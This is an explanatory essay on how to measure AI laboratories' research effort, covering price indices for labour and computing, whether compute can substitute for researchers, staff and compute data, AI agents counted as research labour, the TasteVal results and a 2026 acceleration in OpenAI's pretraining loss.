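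Official releases usually adjust R&D spending for inflation with the GDP deflator, a price index for everything an economy produces. This adjustment barely changes a frontier laboratory's figures. If general prices rise 3%, a doubling of spending is counted as a 1.94-fold increase in effort, regardless of how the prices of researchers and chips changed.

### Dividing spending by a wage

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divides research spending by the wage of skilled workers, a price that is closer to what research costs, and calls the result the effective number of researchers. An industry that spends $1 billion when a skilled worker costs $200,000 a year has 5,000 effective researchers. Bloom and colleagues found that to keep doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

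The method needs only total spending and a standard wage for skilled workers. It also allows for skill, because someone paid twice the standard wage counts as two effective researchers. This works as long as higher pay reflects greater ability, which may not be true in a bidding war. Suppose a laboratory pays 1,000 researchers $500,000 each when the standard wage is $125,000. They count as 4,000 effective researchers. The next year, rivals force the laboratory to pay the same people $1 million each, while the standard wage rises to $130,000. The count rises to about 7,700, although the staff has not changed. Dividing by the laboratory's own average pay would give 1,000 in both years, but would also hide any real improvement in the people it hires.

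Dividing all research spending by a wage causes more trouble for computing, because it treats equipment as if its price rose along with pay. If wages rise 20% and the price of computing falls 40%, the method counts each dollar of computing as 17% less research than the year before, when it actually buys 67% more. At OpenAI, this error would affect most of the research bill, since payments to Microsoft made up 55% of research costs in 2025. The blog Nintil makes a similar point about chipmakers, whose research plausibly includes a lot of capital spending, and notes that Bloom and colleagues address this with a version of their model that includes laboratory equipment.

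### An index with two inputs

A better method removes price changes from labour and computing separately, then combines the two quantities according to their shares of the cost:

growth in effort = (growth in labour)^(labour's cost share) × (growth in computing)^(computing's cost share)

Suppose a laboratory's research spending doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion, split evenly between labour and computing in both years. Wages rise 20% and the price of computing falls 40%.

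| | First year | Second year | Second-year price (first year = 1) | Growth in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | $500 million | $1,000 million | 1.2 | 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67-fold |
| Computing | $500 million | $1,000 million | 0.6 | 2 ÷ 0.6 = 3.33-fold |

Each cost share is one half, so effort grows by a factor of √(1.67 × 3.33), or 2.36. A price index for research gives the same answer. The combined price is √(1.2 × 0.6), or about 0.849, so research became 15% cheaper. Dividing the twofold growth in spending by 0.849 gives 2.36.

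The choice of price index changes the estimated return to research. The table assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples over the same year.

| Adjustment to spending | Growth in effort | Implied return to research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00-fold | 1.6 |
| GDP deflator, up 3% | 1.94-fold | 1.7 |
| Wages only | 1.67-fold | 2.2 |
| Price of computing only | 3.33-fold | 0.9 |
| Two-input index | 2.36-fold | 1.3 |

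Cost shares are reasonable weights if the laboratory can buy as much of each input as it wants, because it would then move money between staff and chips until the last dollar spent on each added equally to its research. If a chip shortage keeps the laboratory from buying as many as it wants, extra computing is worth more than its price, and the index gives computing too little weight.

Cost shares also change. If computing rises from 50% of spending to 70% in a year, statisticians normally use the average, 60%, as its weight when calculating that year's growth.

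The price of computing has to be measured for a fixed amount of work. If a chip rents for $2 an hour in each of two years, but the second year's chip does twice as much work in an hour, the price of computing has halved.

### Whether computing can replace researchers

In the two-input index, a laboratory can partly make up for a shortage of researchers with more computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a laboratory that minimizes its costs raises its computing per researcher by σ%. At σ = 0 the inputs are perfect complements, and extra chips are useless without extra people. When σ is above 1, economists call the inputs substitutes.

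The table applies different values of σ to the example above and to a laboratory that gets ten times the computing but hires no new staff. Both laboratories initially spend the same amount on each input.

| σ | Labour up 1.67-fold, computing up 3.33-fold | Same labour, computing up tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 1.8 |
| 1 (the two-input index) | 2.36 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 2.44 | 4.6 |
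| Perfect substitutes | 2.50 | 5.5 |

Unless σ is close to zero, its value makes little difference in a year when both inputs grow quickly. It matters a great deal when only one input grows, which is the case forecasters have in mind when they ask whether AI systems could speed up research without more chips.

In the two-input example, pay relative to the price of computing doubled (1.2 ÷ 0.6), and so did computing per researcher, as expected when σ = 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this reasoning to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared each laboratory's computing per employee with its wages relative to the price of computing, and estimated σ at 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes.

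They then tried a model in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models. This version uses research computing divided by the computing in a training run. If both grow tenfold, the laboratory can run no more of these experiments than before. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the laboratory in the two-input example also made its training runs 3.33 times as large, it would have more staff but no more frontier experiments, and at σ = 0 its effective research input would not grow.

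The data do not show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio they took from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for that year implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research computing as on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Because Whitfill and Wu assumed a constant ratio, the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

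The result that favours substitution is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. Using only the years from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. A different way of calculating the price of computing gave 0.89, which would make the inputs complements. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but the differences matter to a forecaster who needs to know whether σ is above or below 1.

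Later work has mostly cited the paper as a warning. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites it for the possibility that limited computing for experiments could hold back progress, but leaves such limits out of its own model, which covers only the replacement of human thinking by AI. The model treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. Chan and colleagues also cite the paper among others on computing bottlenecks, but still think AI could speed up research to some extent.

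Until someone has better data, σ = 1 is a sensible default for a yearly series. Statisticians could also publish staff and computing separately, so that forecasters can apply their own value of σ.

### Headcounts and computing capacity

Public figures for staff are weaker than those for computing. Whitfill and Wu took their headcounts from PitchBook, a commercial database of companies that updates them about once a year. The counts do not separate researchers from sales or office staff, and the series in the paper stops in 2024. The growth rates that forecasters use, 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI and 2.4-fold across laboratories, are therefore hard to check against current research headcounts. Author lists on technical reports give only a rough minimum of the number of researchers.

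A company's accounts can be used to estimate its staff numbers if average pay is known. Anthropic's personnel costs were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, or $6.3 billion at a yearly rate. That would pay for 12,600 people at $500,000 each or 6,300 at $1 million. Advertised salaries do not narrow this range much, because a large part of pay comes as shares. Whitfill and Wu assumed that salary made up 40% of total pay, so a $300,000 salary would mean total pay of $750,000. If shares later became a larger part of pay, the same assumption would understate pay per person and overstate the number of staff.

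Some of the labour is done outside the laboratory. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of each year's public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, far below the frontier, so the proportions may differ for large models. If contractors prepare a laboratory's data, a count of its own researchers could miss much of the work behind its progress, so the contractors' pay belongs in the labour half of the index.

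Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The first figure counts arithmetic operations, while the second also reflects how well newer chips run finished models. The right growth rate for a laboratory's research computing therefore depends on how it uses its chips. If it spends 80% of its research computing budget on experiments and 20% on running agents, and each part grows at the corresponding industry rate, its research computing grows about 2.9-fold.

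OpenAI discloses enough to build a rough index of research effort from two inputs, computing and staff. In 2025 its research computing grew 3.1- to 3.9-fold, depending on how it divided its chips between research and customers, and its staff grew 2.3-fold. Computing averaged 55% to 60% of research spending over 2024 and 2025. Weighted by these shares, effort grew 2.7- to 3.2-fold, while research spending grew about 2.5-fold. If efficiency tripled, the return to research was about 1.2 measured by spending and 1.0 to 1.1 measured by the index.

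Two parts of this estimate are weak. The computing figures compare OpenAI's chips at the end of each year, while the spending covers whole years, so the index may overstate growth if many chips arrived late in 2025. The staff figure includes people who are not researchers, and the estimate uses it to represent all research spending other than computing.

### AI systems as research labour

Official counts of research personnel include only people. If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and AI agents that do the work of another 4,000, it still reports 1,000 full-time equivalents. If it also records the agents' computing cost under general software or customer services, their work is missing from its research spending too.

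Whitfill and Wu's model includes AI in research labour by adding the number of AI copies a laboratory can run to its number of human researchers, assuming each copy can do everything a researcher can. The laboratory would then have 5,000 units of research labour. If its computing for experiments stayed the same, the two-input index would rise 2.2-fold. Effort would rise 2.7-fold at σ = 2.58 and would not rise at σ = 0.

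Current AI systems do not fully replace researchers, so statisticians would need to measure how much they add. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, collects reports from people who use them. Researchers put their own productivity gain at about fourfold in Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model and about twofold in a METR study, but both reports advise great caution. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts instead from Anthropic's report that contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

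These estimates could change an effort series more than any choice of price index. If AI doubled each researcher's output in the second year of the two-input example, labour would grow 3.33-fold instead of 1.67-fold, and effort would grow 3.33-fold instead of 2.36-fold. If AI quadrupled that output, effort would grow 4.7-fold. The computing half of the index would have to exclude the computing that runs the agents, or the index would count the same work twice.

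Chan and colleagues propose several measures that a company could report without estimating productivity. These include computing's share of research spending, the number and seniority of researchers, how the company divides its computing among research activities, and which actions AI systems may take without human approval. Software could also record how researchers spend their hours, which might show a shift from writing code to checking it. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect the computing measures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

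When computing gets cheaper, its share of spending can stay the same even as a laboratory automates its research. In the two-input example, the share stays at 50% although each researcher has twice as much computing as before. Chip-hours per researcher would show the change. The number of researchers is also an ambiguous sign of automation, because a laboratory that is automating quickly may also be hiring quickly, as frontier laboratories have been.

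### What TasteVal measured

A controlled test can show how much an AI researcher contributes, at least on narrow tasks. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight machine learning problems. The person or model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

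Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, matched the best human attempt on each problem with less than half the computing, a 2.3-fold advantage (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Final scores, which are not adjusted for the computing a model used, have doubled about every 15 months in both periods.

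In this test, better choices of experiment substituted for computing, which supports the view that σ is above zero. But every experiment ran on a single chip and had a quick, reliable score, so the test is weak evidence on whether researchers need experiments near the size of a frontier model. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. They did not test whether models choose worthwhile problems. None of the AI or human solutions they classified contained a truly new component.

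An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including the cost of running the experiments. If a laboratory ran 100,000 such attempts in a year, a statistician could value them at their cost, $28 million, or at what experts would have charged, $912 million. The $28 million belongs in the accounts as research spending. The $912 million is closer to the value of the labour the agents replaced, but it is too high if the laboratory would never have paid people to do most of that work.

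A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same gain as both effort and progress. If a model chooses experiments well enough to get as much from 1,000 chip-hours as experts would from 2,300, an effort series should still record 1,000 chip-hours. The gain then appears as a higher return to research. A forecaster can instead treat it as an increase in labour, but must then expect a lower return.

### The faster gains in pretraining

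In November 2026 OpenAI gave forecasters a new measure of progress to compare with research effort. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the figures for models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

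AI systems that do research could explain the change, but so could events unrelated to automation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing power that was already available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research.

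The data may also exaggerate the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the series shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. The models also split text into pieces differently, and the test used a small amount of text from OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the curve's shape is a measurement error, but accepts that it is possible.

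A yearly total for research effort would not have shown how much progress that effort produced. OpenAI's research computing at least tripled in 2025, while its pretraining loss barely changed. Comparing each year's progress with the same year's effort would have given a very low return in 2025 and a very high one in 2026, even if the 2025 research caused the later gains.

For example, suppose effort doubles every year for three years while efficiency grows 1.5-fold, 1.5-fold and then 12-fold. The yearly returns are 0.6, 0.6 and 3.6. Over the whole period, efficiency grows 27-fold and effort eightfold, for a return of 1.6. A forecaster who compared only the third year with the second would conclude that research had become six times as productive.

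Quarterly figures with separate lines for each use of computing would have been more informative. If OpenAI had scaled up pretraining after a long pause, chip-hours for large pretraining runs would have jumped shortly before the new models appeared. If stored-up human research was responsible, staff time on pretraining would have been high for two years before loss began to fall faster. If automation was responsible, computing for internal agents should have risen steeply. OpenAI did report that internal agents' share of its research computing rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. But much of that growth came after the break in February, and an increase in agents' work does not show that the agents caused the improvement.

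The series would also need to separate pretraining from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and cautioned that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If a laboratory moves half its researchers from reinforcement learning to pretraining, its total effort stays the same, but its models' loss may fall faster while its progress in reinforcement learning slows.
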